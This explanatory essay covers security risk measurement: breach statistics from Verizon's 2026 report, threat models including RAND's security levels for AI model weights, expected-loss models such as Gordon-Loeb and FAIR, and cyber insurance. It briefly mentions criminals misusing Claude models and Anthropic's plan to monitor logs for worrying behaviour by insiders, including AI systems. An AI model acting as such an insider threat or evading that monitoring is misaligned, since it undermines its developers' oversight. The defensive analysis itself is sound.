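Strict controls could work. One bank required two people to handle unissued cards and PINs, and its losses rose tenfold after a manager abolished the rule to cut costs. Elsewhere, staff bypassed the controls. Two branch officials were each supposed to type in half of a key when an engineer serviced a machine, but managers happily gave him both halves because they disliked standing around while he worked.

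Anderson also listed weaknesses that were more technical. Researchers at a Canadian bank had estimated that finding a key protecting traffic between banks would take about £30,000 of computer time, which organized crime could easily afford. Only two of the technical cases he listed had led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as setup mistakes.

His method would have missed some thefts. Someone who had broken a bank's cipher would have left the same trace as the clerk in Hastings, a withdrawal the customer denied making, and the bank would probably have blamed the customer.

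### What Verizon counted

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the American telecommunications company Verizon, is a much larger and more recent record. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon collected the cases from almost a hundred organizations, including investigators, police forces and insurers. An incident counts as a breach only if data definitely reached someone who had no right to it.

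| First step in the breach | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Abusing credentials, such as a stolen password | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting | not listed | 6% |

Pretexting means deceiving someone with an invented story, for instance by phoning a help desk and pretending to be a locked-out employee. It often overlaps with credential abuse, which Verizon says would have stood at 16% without the new category. So relabeling accounts for a third of the nine-point fall in credential abuse.

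Credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times its share of first steps. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a company's web server, finds an administrator's password there, and uses it to log in to the server that holds the customer files. The table lists this breach under software flaws, but it also counts toward the 39% because the attacker later used a stolen password. In a slightly different sample, exploited flaws appear at some stage in 32% of breaches, close to their share of first steps. Attackers seem to use flaws mainly to get in, and passwords both to get in and to move around. A company that neglected two-factor authentication because of the table would lose a chance to stop the attacker at the second step.

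People also contributed unintentionally to 62% of breaches, by falling for a trick or making a mistake. That figure overlaps with the others and has barely changed from 60% the year before.

### Known flaws and slow repairs

Organizations are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so the rise in exploited flaws need not mean that attackers have become more ingenious. The American government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of such flaws, which Verizon compared with scans of more than 13,000 organizations. In 2025 these organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. They had fixed another 58% on some machines but not all, and had not fixed the remaining 16% on any.

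When organizations did fix a flaw everywhere, they took a median of 43 days, up from 32. They patched individual machines sooner, but an attacker may need only one unpatched machine, and 35% of individual instances were still open four weeks after detection. About 9% looked likely to stay open indefinitely.

Verizon attributes the decline to the work outgrowing organizations' capacity to do it. The typical organization had 16 listed flaws to deal with, up from 11 the year before. In one scanning company's data, the number of flaw instances had grown almost eightfold since 2022. Laziness is a poor explanation, since organizations patched 30% more instances before CISA listed the flaw than they had in 2024, although these were a smaller share of the total.

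There may also be a limit to how fast anyone can patch. In every year, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open after a week, however mature the organization's procedures were. Rapid7 found that attackers exploited severe flaws an average of three days after disclosure, so even a well-run company will sometimes patch too late.

Defenders had plenty of time to fix many other flaws. Of the 1,526 flaws in CISA's catalog in February 2026, 991 had shown some sign of attack in the previous year. Nearly half of those showed signs of attack almost every day, and 80% of that group dated from before 2024. These are signs of attempts, many of which presumably failed, but attackers would have little reason to keep trying old flaws if everyone had fixed them.

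The same kind of data can help an organization decide what to patch first. Verizon tracked about 1,000 flaws over six years and estimated the chance that attackers would use a flaw within the next 30 days, given how long ago they last used it. The chance fell by about half after 30 days without an attack, then halved again at 90 days and again at around nine months. After a year it was about the same as for a flaw nobody had ever exploited. A flaw that attackers used last week is therefore usually more urgent than one they haven't used since last year.

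A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix, so quick patching can't prevent the first attacks. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that breaches beginning with an exploited flaw had almost tripled in a year, and linked the rise to zero-days such as the one in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. One zero-day in a popular program can expose thousands of organizations, so the number of zero-days is a poor measure of how many breaches they cause.

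The 31% in the 2026 edition combines zero-days with flaws that had a fix. Verizon's figures on patching also come from separate datasets, so they don't show how many of the breached organizations had failed to install an available patch. Slow patching is probably a large part of the explanation, but nobody has measured how large.

### Did AI cause the rise?

Verizon's publicity emphasized AI. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that nearly a third of breaches start with exploited flaws "in an AI world". SecurityInfoWatch relayed Verizon's claim that AI had cut the time attackers need from months to hours in some cases. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, went further in the headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), which linked the 31% figure to AI-assisted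 attacks.

The 31% includes every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI, so that headline is wrong. Verizon's evidence on AI comes from separate records of 793 malicious users whom Anthropic caught misusing its Claude models between March 2025 and February 2026. When these users wanted help getting into a system, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% exploiting flaws.

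Attackers' use of AI doesn't seem to be enough to explain the rise in exploited flaws. They sought AI's help with phishing more often, yet phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16%. AI may still help more with exploiting flaws than with phishing, and Verizon calls the 32% concerning. But most of the help was with familiar techniques. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique that appeared in one or none. Verizon concludes that AI mainly lets attackers do known things faster and at a larger scale. The sample covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught using its models.

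Verizon's breach data also ends in October 2025, before the surge in disclosed flaws that Beazley Security attributed to AI in 2026. The next edition will be a better test of AI's effect if Verizon can tell which attackers used AI.

### One supplier's keys

An attack campaign involving the software company Salesloft shows how much damage an ordinary theft can do. Many businesses keep their customer records on Salesforce, an online service, and some had connected it to Drift, a Salesloft plugin. The customer gives a plugin a token, a string of characters that Salesforce accepts as proof of permission, so that the plugin doesn't need a password each time.

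According to Verizon, the attackers first obtained either the tokens belonging to Drift's customers or the keys for producing such tokens. They then presented the tokens to Salesforce and copied the customers' data. The tokens gave them the access that Drift already had, so they didn't have to defeat Salesforce's encryption or find a new flaw in its software. The theft from one supplier exposed the records of many companies without any of them having to make a mistake at the time.

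Verizon admits that the victims at first seem to have had no way to prevent this, but it traces many of the year's similar incidents to missing two-factor authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced, and accounts with more access than they needed. Two-factor authentication at login would not have stopped someone who already had a valid token. Narrower permissions would have limited what the thief could copy, but suppliers are slow to set them. In one sample of suppliers' cloud systems, fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

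This kind of dependence is common. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, although that includes cases where the third party's only involvement was a flaw in its software.

### From the record to priorities

The most common cause of breaches in a table like Verizon's doesn't necessarily deserve the largest share of a security budget. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that although ransomware featured in 48% of breaches, this doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and a contributor hears about it.

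Espionage is the kind of breach most likely to be missing from the record. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, while a spy tries to stay unnoticed for years. Among the more complex breaches, which Verizon calls system intrusions, 88% had a financial motive and 12% were espionage. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose, for illustration, Verizon's contributors hear about 90% of the financial breaches and only 20% of the espionage. Espionage would then make up 38% of the true total, more than three times its share of the record.

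The contributors aren't a random sample either, as Verizon acknowledges. Its margin of error of 0.9 percentage points covers only chance variation, not the bias from missing a whole class of victims. The share of breaches in its category for miscellaneous errors, such as sending data to the wrong person, fell from 25% in the 2024 edition to 8% in 2026. This is probably because Verizon recorded far more ransomware, which reduced the share of everything else, rather than because office workers became much more careful. For the 2026 edition, Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. If many of those campaigns relied on a single flaw, some of the rise from 20% to 31% comes from the way Verizon gathered its cases.

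An attack can also be rare because a defense is stopping it. Anderson describes a British university with a cash machine that sent unencrypted PINs and account details over a telephone line to a branch several miles away. Anyone who tapped the line could have forged thousands of cards. If all banks had stopped using encryption because his survey showed that criminals don't attack it, tapping telephone lines might soon have become a common fraud. The record of past fraud is therefore a better guide to where a bank should spend more money than to which existing defenses it can remove.

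Weakly defended systems help separate the two explanations. Some large banks in Anderson's survey still used old ciphers of their own design, and one network of more than forty banks merely added a constant to its data. If many criminals had been looking for ciphers to break, Anderson would probably have found more than two losses among his technical cases. The criminals' lack of interest seems to have protected these banks at least as much as the encryption did.

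Attackers' interest in a target can change quickly. Anderson noted that organized crime in many countries ignored cash machines for years, but losses rose dramatically once it took notice. A bank that based its security budget on the previous decade's losses would have been unprepared.

The most common kind of breach also doesn't necessarily do the most harm. A ransomware attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 disrupted online sales, stock tracking and refrigerator monitoring for weeks, at an estimated cost of £300 million. The median ransom in Verizon's data was $139,875. In a table of causes, the Marks & Spencer attack counts as one breach, the same as an attack on a dental practice that refuses to pay and restores its files from a backup.

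Martin-Vegue suggests starting with the record and adjusting it with local evidence, such as an organization's past incidents and what hired testers find. He imagines a hospital in a sector where, according to the record, phishing followed by stolen passwords is common. The hospital has been phished twice in eighteen months, and it requires two-factor authentication for email and patient records but not for remote access to its network. Extending the requirement to remote access is an obvious priority, even though the hospital still can't say how likely a breach is.

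## Which attackers should a defense be built to stop?

A spy who doesn't need a profit can attack almost anyone, but that doesn't mean everyone should prepare for spies. *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a comic essay by a researcher then at Microsoft, reduces the choice of a threat model to whether the attacker is the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Mickens argues that a good password and some caution about strange emails will probably be enough against anyone else, but that nothing will help against the Mossad. In his example, encrypted web traffic doesn't deter its agents, who swap the victim's phone for a piece of uranium shaped like a phone.

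He mainly criticizes security research, complaining that the villains in its threat models have "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers". In one of his invented examples, researchers work on an attack on pacemakers that threatens only the 0.002% of people who have both a pacemaker and bitter enemies among electronics hobbyists. He would rather they found a way to generate strong passwords that people can remember. The odd constraints have a purpose, since a researcher can't prove that a protocol is safe without stating exactly what the attacker can do. But the attacker this describes may not exist. Someone who can intercept every message on a network, for instance, could probably also bribe the recipient.

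Mickens thinks researchers are just as unrealistic about defenders. Many papers assume that a public key infrastructure exists, meaning a system for establishing which encryption key belongs to whom, although building one is extremely hard. Others rely on programmers to label every piece of data by its sensitivity. He predicts that programmers, wanting to finish work, will use whichever label lets the program run.

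### The attackers in between

Mickens's table of threats lists an ex-partner who breaks into your email, criminals who use your account to send spam, and the Mossad. Many real attackers fit none of these categories. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft, which spends far more on security than any individual could. Readers of Schneier's blog made a similar objection in the comments on *Mickens on Security* (2015), where one asked where Mickens would put the group that hacked Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. A good password did little to protect the site's users, because the hackers took the records from the company.

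Another reader pointed out that a defense can be useful against an intelligence agency without stopping it. Suppose an agency has $10 million and can read unencrypted messages for $1 per person. It can then watch ten million people. If encryption forces it to break into people's phones for $10,000 each, it can watch only 1,000. Mickens is right that encryption won't save someone the Mossad has chosen to target, but it protects nearly everyone else whose messages an agency could otherwise read.

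### A small clinic

To match a defense to its attackers, a defender lists who they are, what each wants and what each can spend. She then adds measures, starting with the most worthwhile, until the next one would cost more than it saves.

Suppose a clinic with 5,000 patients lists its possible attackers. A nosy employee wants to read a neighbor's file and will spend almost nothing. Recording who opens each file, and checking the record now and then, should discourage most such people. A ransomware gang wants money and won't spend much on one clinic when there are thousands of others. An intelligence agency could spend millions on a single patient's file or bribe the receptionist, but it is unlikely to be interested. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports of leaked documents, though they also planned to plant millions of devices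 and programs for later use.

So the clinic concentrates on ransomware. Say the chance of an attack is 4% a year and an attack would cost the clinic $300,000, for an expected loss of $12,000 a year. Two-factor authentication and automatic updates cost $3,000 a year and halve the chance of an attack, which saves $6,000. Offline backups cost $2,000 a year and halve the damage from the remaining attacks, which saves another $3,000. A monitoring service would stop nine attacks in ten for $8,000 a year. On its own, it would be worth buying because it would save $10,800. After the cheaper measures, it would save only $2,700, so the clinic should not buy it.

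However, that sum leaves out the patients. If the gang also publishes their records, costing each patient $100 on average, every attack does a further $500,000 of damage that backups can't reduce. At the remaining 2% chance of an attack, that is $10,000 a year. Monitoring would now save $11,700, well above its price, but a clinic that counts only its own losses would decide against it.

### A company with valuable model weights

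An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which encode what it can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why someone would steal them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run a stolen model for an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

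RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. They divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", based on resources and skill, and the experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5. Each class has a matching security level, which is the protection a company needs to stop attackers of that class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and generally adds measures against the methods that first become feasible for its class of attackers.

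| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval from several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
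| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states give top priority | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's top two security levels divide the attacker Mickens calls the Mossad into two classes, and the same agency can belong to either, depending on how badly it wants the weights. RAND describes SL4 attackers as able to run routine operations more than 100 times a year, while top-priority operations are rare even for the strongest states. A company might be able to stop a routine operation even if it could not survive a top-priority one.

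Some exotic threats also become realistic at SL4, which includes protection against the simplest ways of eavesdropping on the radiation from electronic equipment. Murray thought this attack was worth worrying about only for very sensitive systems that face a nation state, and RAND likewise leaves the protection out of its lower levels.

Limiting outgoing data can slow a strong attacker. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying them would take 23 days, which gives the company a chance to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and severely hamper legitimate use.

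They agreed far more about SL1 and SL2 than about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could do much to stop a state's top-priority operation, which is roughly Mickens's view. RAND defines systems at the first four levels as "likely" to stop their attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has proposed a national effort to reach that level.

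Some companies may have more basic problems. SL2 requires them to keep weights off local devices, but *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still store them on researchers' own laptops. Guarding the weights doesn't protect the ideas behind them either. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that someone can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation.

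RAND doesn't tell companies which level to choose. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of having its weights stolen, and the theft would cost it $200 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so it would lose money by spending $50 million a year to move from SL3 to SL4, even if that removed the whole risk. If the thief would also do $5 billion of harm to other people, the total expected loss is $260 million a year, and halving the risk would save $130 million a year, well above the $50 million expense. The company's most profitable level of security may therefore be well below the level that is best for everyone.

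How much an attacker can spend is also hard to estimate. A new exploit may cost $500,000, but states reuse the exploits they already have, so a company that assumes every attack costs that much will underestimate how often a state can afford to attack.

### Whom developers say they defend against

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic designs its current protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that use new chains of zero-days. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same outsiders, but also some of the insiders that Anthropic excludes. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other leading developer can yet stop the governments it excludes, although it presumably can't inspect its competitors' defenses.

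RAND's 2024 report found that voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's often named the attackers a model should be safe from, but had not yet set out concrete security plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and about the same for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic won't commit to meeting these recommendations alone, because it fears that developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development. Its own plans include researching how to stop the best-resourced attackers and logging all critical development work. AI would check the logs for worrying behavior by insiders, including AI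 systems.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its defenses were meant to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger it had in mind, many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

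The second reason is weak, because one employee can publish the weights, and then anyone with enough computing power can use them without safeguards. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The first reason is better, but only as long as jailbreaking stays easier than theft. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other routes to a model without safeguards, for example by checking customers more strictly.

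Anthropic's openness about which attackers it can't stop is useful because customers and governments can plan for them. But unlike a clinic, an AI company can't justify leaving intelligence agencies off the list of attackers it defends against by saying they have little interest in its files.

### When attackers' abilities spread

A defender who prepares only for today's likely attackers assumes that those attackers won't acquire the tools of stronger ones. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. In May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread and, according to RAND, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In June NotPetya, a program that destroyed data, also used it and did an estimated $10 billion or more in damage.

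Western governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so these attacks are mainly examples of one state's tools passing to other states. But ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue, the exploit used in both attacks, for purposes such as mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. WannaCry also disrupted British hospitals that intelligence agencies had no particular reason to attack. A clinic that had reasonably decided not to defend against intelligence agencies could still have lost its files to a tool that one of them had built.

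The clinic in the example would probably have been safe, though, because it installs updates automatically and Microsoft had released a fix in March. Once a state's tool leaks, defenders can study it too, and an inexpensive measure may be enough to stop it.

The market for commercial spyware is harder to deal with, because sellers keep the flaws they exploit secret. Companies such as Israel's NSO Group sell governments ready-made tools for breaking into phones, so a state with no skilled hackers can buy the means to attack a journalist or a dissident. One commenter on Schneier's blog warned in 2015 that intelligence staff could make a lot of money by selling their techniques to criminals and private companies. Until phone makers learn of the flaws, the price of each attack may be most people's main protection.

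AI may spread these abilities faster as well as make more attacks profitable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists spyware vendors, criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups among those who misused its Claude models. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, and concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate an attack, and no longer in their technical skill. The study covers only people Anthropic caught, but if the finding holds more widely, a small group with little expertise could belong in a higher class than its budget suggests.

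### When is it too late to revise?

The clinic can review its threat model every year and buy the monitoring service if gangs become more capable. If it reacts too slowly, it may suffer one bad attack. It can then restore its files and be better prepared for the next, but if the attackers publish patients' records, nobody can make them private again.

An AI company can't recover stolen weights, and better security afterwards protects only its later models. RAND also expects some SL5 measures to take years, because companies may have to rethink how they build data centers. If a defense takes four years to build and the company gets one year's warning of a stronger attacker, it has to start three years before the warning to finish in time.

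RAND says that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, so a company might learn that a state wanted its weights only after the state has them. The company therefore has to choose its defenses according to who might attack by the time those defenses are ready. That will sometimes mean paying for protection against an attacker who never comes. RAND suggests that companies should normally complete one security level before investing in the next, but that those needing several levels within a few years should begin the slowest measures while they are still finishing the basic ones.

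## Can security risk be measured in money?

The clinic in the invented example could work out that a monitoring service wasn't worth buying because the example supplied both the yearly chance of an attack (4%) and the loss ($300,000). A real clinic has to estimate these numbers, and so does anyone else who wants to base security spending on expected loss instead of trying to block everything. Security specialists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, but they have become much better at calculating with the numbers than at estimating them.

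### Annualized loss expectancy

Annualized loss expectancy (ALE) is the expected loss per year from one kind of incident. If a firm has a 20% chance each year of losing $500,000, its ALE is $100,000. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 5% lowers the ALE to $25,000, so it is worth up to $75,000 a year. Herley's test for security advice has the same form.

The term was already a section heading in the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974). The Bureau built a whole method on it in FIPS 65, its 1979 guideline based on Courtney's procedure. Agencies would have little data, so the Bureau asked for estimates only to the nearest factor of ten. It saw no important difference between a loss of $110,000 and one of $145,000, or between an event that happens 12 times a year and one that happens 30. It wanted agencies to put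 a dollar figure even on a career ruined by leaked data, since courts already award money for such harm.

One of the Bureau's examples is a payment system in which an employee could redirect checks to his own address. If one or two hundred people know about the weakness, the Bureau suggests assuming one fraud every three years. If nearly a thousand know, it suggests one every hundred days. If each fraud costs $10,000, the ALE is about $3,000 on the first assumption and $30,000 on the second, so a safeguard costing $10,000 a year is worth buying only if the second is right. The Bureau told agencies to refine such estimates when choosing safeguards, but an agency with no record of these frauds would have little basis for doing so.

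A more serious flaw is that very different risks can have the same ALE. A 0.1% chance of losing $100 million also comes to $100,000 a year. In the Bureau's table, losing $100 every day and losing $10 million once in 300 years both come to about $30,000 a year. Most organizations could absorb the daily loss indefinitely, but the $10 million loss might close them down.

Estimates of rare losses are also much harder to check. A firm with a 20% chance of an incident each year will probably see one within a few years. A firm with a 0.1% annual chance has a 99% chance of going a decade without an incident, and would very probably do so even if the true annual chance were five times higher.

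### How much should a firm spend?

ALE helps a firm judge one safeguard at a time. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much it should spend in total. Let v be the vulnerability, meaning the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. Let L be the potential loss, which is the damage from a breach times the chance that anyone attacks. If the firm invests z dollars, the chance of success falls to S(z), and the net benefit is

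[v − S(z)] × L − z.

One form they consider for S(z) is v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. An extra dollar then prevents αvL/(αz + 1)² dollars of expected loss. The firm should keep spending until this equals one dollar, which happens at

z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α.

If v = 0.5, L = $1 million and α = 0.00001, then αvL is 5 and the best investment is about $124,000, or 25% of the $500,000 expected loss. This lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to 22%. Spending $400,000 would lower it to 10%, but the spending and the remaining expected loss would total $500,000, so the firm would be no better off than if it had spent nothing.

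With this form of S, the best investment never exceeds a quarter of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that it is always less than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, for two families of functions: v/(αz + 1)^β with β at least 1, and v^(αz+1). In the second family, the firm may do best to spend nothing on its most vulnerable information. With L at $400,000 and the same α, it should spend money only on information whose vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell a division when so many people know about the sale that keeping it secret would cost more than it is worth.

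Other researchers later showed that the 37% limit holds whenever S is log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. If r is the fraction of the original risk that remains at the best investment, log-convexity and the condition for z* imply that z* is at most vL × r × ln(1/r), and r × ln(1/r) is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

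Security spending doesn't have to behave like that. Kjell Hausken considered functions in which early spending achieves little until enough protection is in place, and found that the best investment could exceed Gordon and Loeb's limit. Hausken had dropped some of their assumptions, but Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept them all and still constructed cases where the best investment is up to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing one technical condition, Willemson got arbitrarily close to 100%. In those cases, each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left. If $490,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $500,000, the firm should spend all $490,000.

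So the 37% limit isn't a general rule for security budgets. It also applies only to spending beyond a firm's existing security measures, and Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for catastrophic losses.

They also held the chance of an attack fixed, although attackers respond to defenses. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) adds an attacker who keeps trying as long as it pays. Suppose a breach would cost the firm $1 million and earn the attacker the same, each attempt costs him $100,000, and v is 75%. Gordon and Loeb's formula, with the same α as before, recommends spending $174,000. By Ebel and Mitra's formulas, the attacker then makes 3.6 attempts, up from 1.9 if the firm spends nothing, and still gets in 69% of the time. The firm's total expected cost is about $861,000. If it spends $688,000 instead, the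 attacker stays away because an attempt is no longer worth making.

On these numbers, a half-measure is therefore a poor investment, as the binary model would predict. But the firm doesn't have to block every attack. It can stop adding protection once attacking becomes unprofitable, when almost 10% of attempts would still succeed.

### Simulating ten thousand years

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jack Jones developed while head of information security at the insurer Nationwide, deals with ALE's main flaw by keeping the whole range of possible losses. An analyst splits the risk into how often losses happen and how large they are, then splits the frequency into how often someone attacks and how often an attack succeeds. She usually estimates each quantity as a range, and a computer combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from them thousands of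 times and counting the results.

Suppose criminals make four serious attempts a year on a firm's payment system, and one in 20 succeeds, which gives one incident every five years. The analyst thinks 70% of incidents would cost $100,000, 25% would cost $500,000 and 5% would cost $5 million. For each simulated year, the program draws a number from 1 to 100, and there is an incident if the number is 20 or less. A second draw then sets the size of the loss. One year might draw 57 and pass without an incident. The next might draw 12 and then 83, which falls in the band for a $500,000 loss. A run of 10,000 years should come out close to this:

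| Loss in the year | Number of years | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | 1,400 | $140 million |
| $500,000 | 500 | $250 million |
| $5 million | 100 | $500 million |

The ALE is $89,000, but the firm can now see that most years bring no losses and that the worst 1% of years account for more than half of the total. If it could survive a $500,000 loss but not a $5 million one, it knows to insure against the larger losses.

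The simulation is only as accurate as the analyst's guesses, and simulating another million years wouldn't improve them. If 10% of incidents would cost $5 million and only 65% would cost $100,000, the ALE rises to $138,000. The firm can't tell from its own history which guess is right, because it would expect a $5 million loss about once a century under the original guess and once every 50 years under the new one.

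### Insurers and shared software

An insurer sees far more incidents than any one firm, so it should be able to estimate them better. Cyber policies typically pay for lost business, system recovery, investigations, legal costs and ransoms. Lost business is commonly the largest part of a claim, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Applicants usually have to say whether they use two-factor authentication, keep offline backups and patch promptly.

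These answers haven't always affected the price much. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at RAND read the documents that insurers file with American state regulators, and reported in 2019 that insurers priced many policies at a flat rate or mainly by the firm's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated policies took account of particular security measures. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with their claims and found that firms that systematically turned off unneeded features and tightened settings were almost six times less likely to have had an incident than firms that didn't. Such firms are probably more careful in other ways too, so the settings may not explain the whole difference.

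Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss every year. It expects 100 claims a year, and if the losses are independent it will almost never get more than 150. Now suppose all the firms use the same software, and once a century a flaw in it costs each of them $1 million. Each firm's ALE is still $10,000, and the insurer's average loss is still $100 million a year. But in the year the flaw hits, the insurer owes $10 billion, about two-thirds of what Reuters says the whole cyber insurance market was worth in 2025.

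NotPetya came close to being that kind of event. It first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software that many foreign companies also used. Merck, an American drug company, put its losses at about $1.4 billion, out of an estimated $10 billion total. The food company Mondelez claimed more than $100 million. Losses are called heavy-tailed when a few rare events make up much of the total, and averages from ordinary years are a poor guide to such losses.

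Mondelez and Merck both claimed on their property insurance. Western governments had blamed Russia for the attack, so the insurers refused to pay, citing clauses that excluded "hostile or warlike" acts by governments. Mondelez sued Zurich in 2018 and settled in 2022. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, reasoning that the clause was about traditional warfare and that the insurers could have reworded it to exclude cyberattacks. An appeal court agreed in 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in early 2024.

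Insurers then changed their policy wording. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, says that policies now widely exclude state-backed attacks, following bulletins from the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2022 and 2024. This makes the remaining risk easier to price, but a company hit by another attack like NotPetya has to bear the loss itself or argue with its insurer about who was behind the attack.

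### Are the numbers worth having?

The strongest doubts concern the evidence. Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) reviewed 90 papers from 1981 to 2008 that proposed ways of measuring security. Few had tested their methods against data from systems in use, so it was unclear whether most of the methods worked. The Gordon-Loeb model has the same problem. Nobody has measured α for a real firm, and Willemson saw no reason to think that either of the original families of functions described a real case.

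Data on losses often comes from surveys, a method Florêncio and Herley criticized in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate the losses of 200 million adults. Each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. That respondent may have misremembered or typed an extra zero. These errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss. Florêncio and Herley found that one or two unverified answers often supplied three-quarters of an estimate. Gordon and Loeb's paper opens with a survey's average loss of over $2 million per organization, which covers only the organizations that gave a figure.

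This is a problem for critics of absolutism as well as for consultants. Courtney's rule, never to spend more on fixing a flaw than it would cost to tolerate it, is little use to someone who can't estimate what the flaw costs.

Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen defend measurement in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016). They argue that people should compare a rough estimate with the usual alternative, a chart that labels risks high, medium or low. Those labels are based on estimates too, but unstated ones. A manager who pays $75,000 a year for protection against a $500,000 loss is implicitly betting that it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least 15 percentage points. If she states the figure, a colleague can dispute it, and a few years of incidents may show that she was wrong.

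That seems right for losses that happen fairly often. It works less well for a 0.1% chance of losing $100 million, because a few years without an incident wouldn't correct even a very bad estimate. Calculating a break-even point is more useful here, as Mueller and Stewart did for terrorism. A $30,000 safeguard that halves the risk of the $100 million loss is worth buying if the yearly chance of that loss is above 0.06%. The firm still has to judge whether the chance is above that threshold, but it doesn't need to know the exact figure.

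### Excluding AI, or covering it

Insurers have recently had to decide what to do about AI, a risk for which they have very little claims data. At first, most policies didn't mention it, so a liability policy might have paid when a chatbot defamed someone. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* calls this "silent AI" coverage. Merck's insurers similarly had to pay for a cyberattack under property policies.

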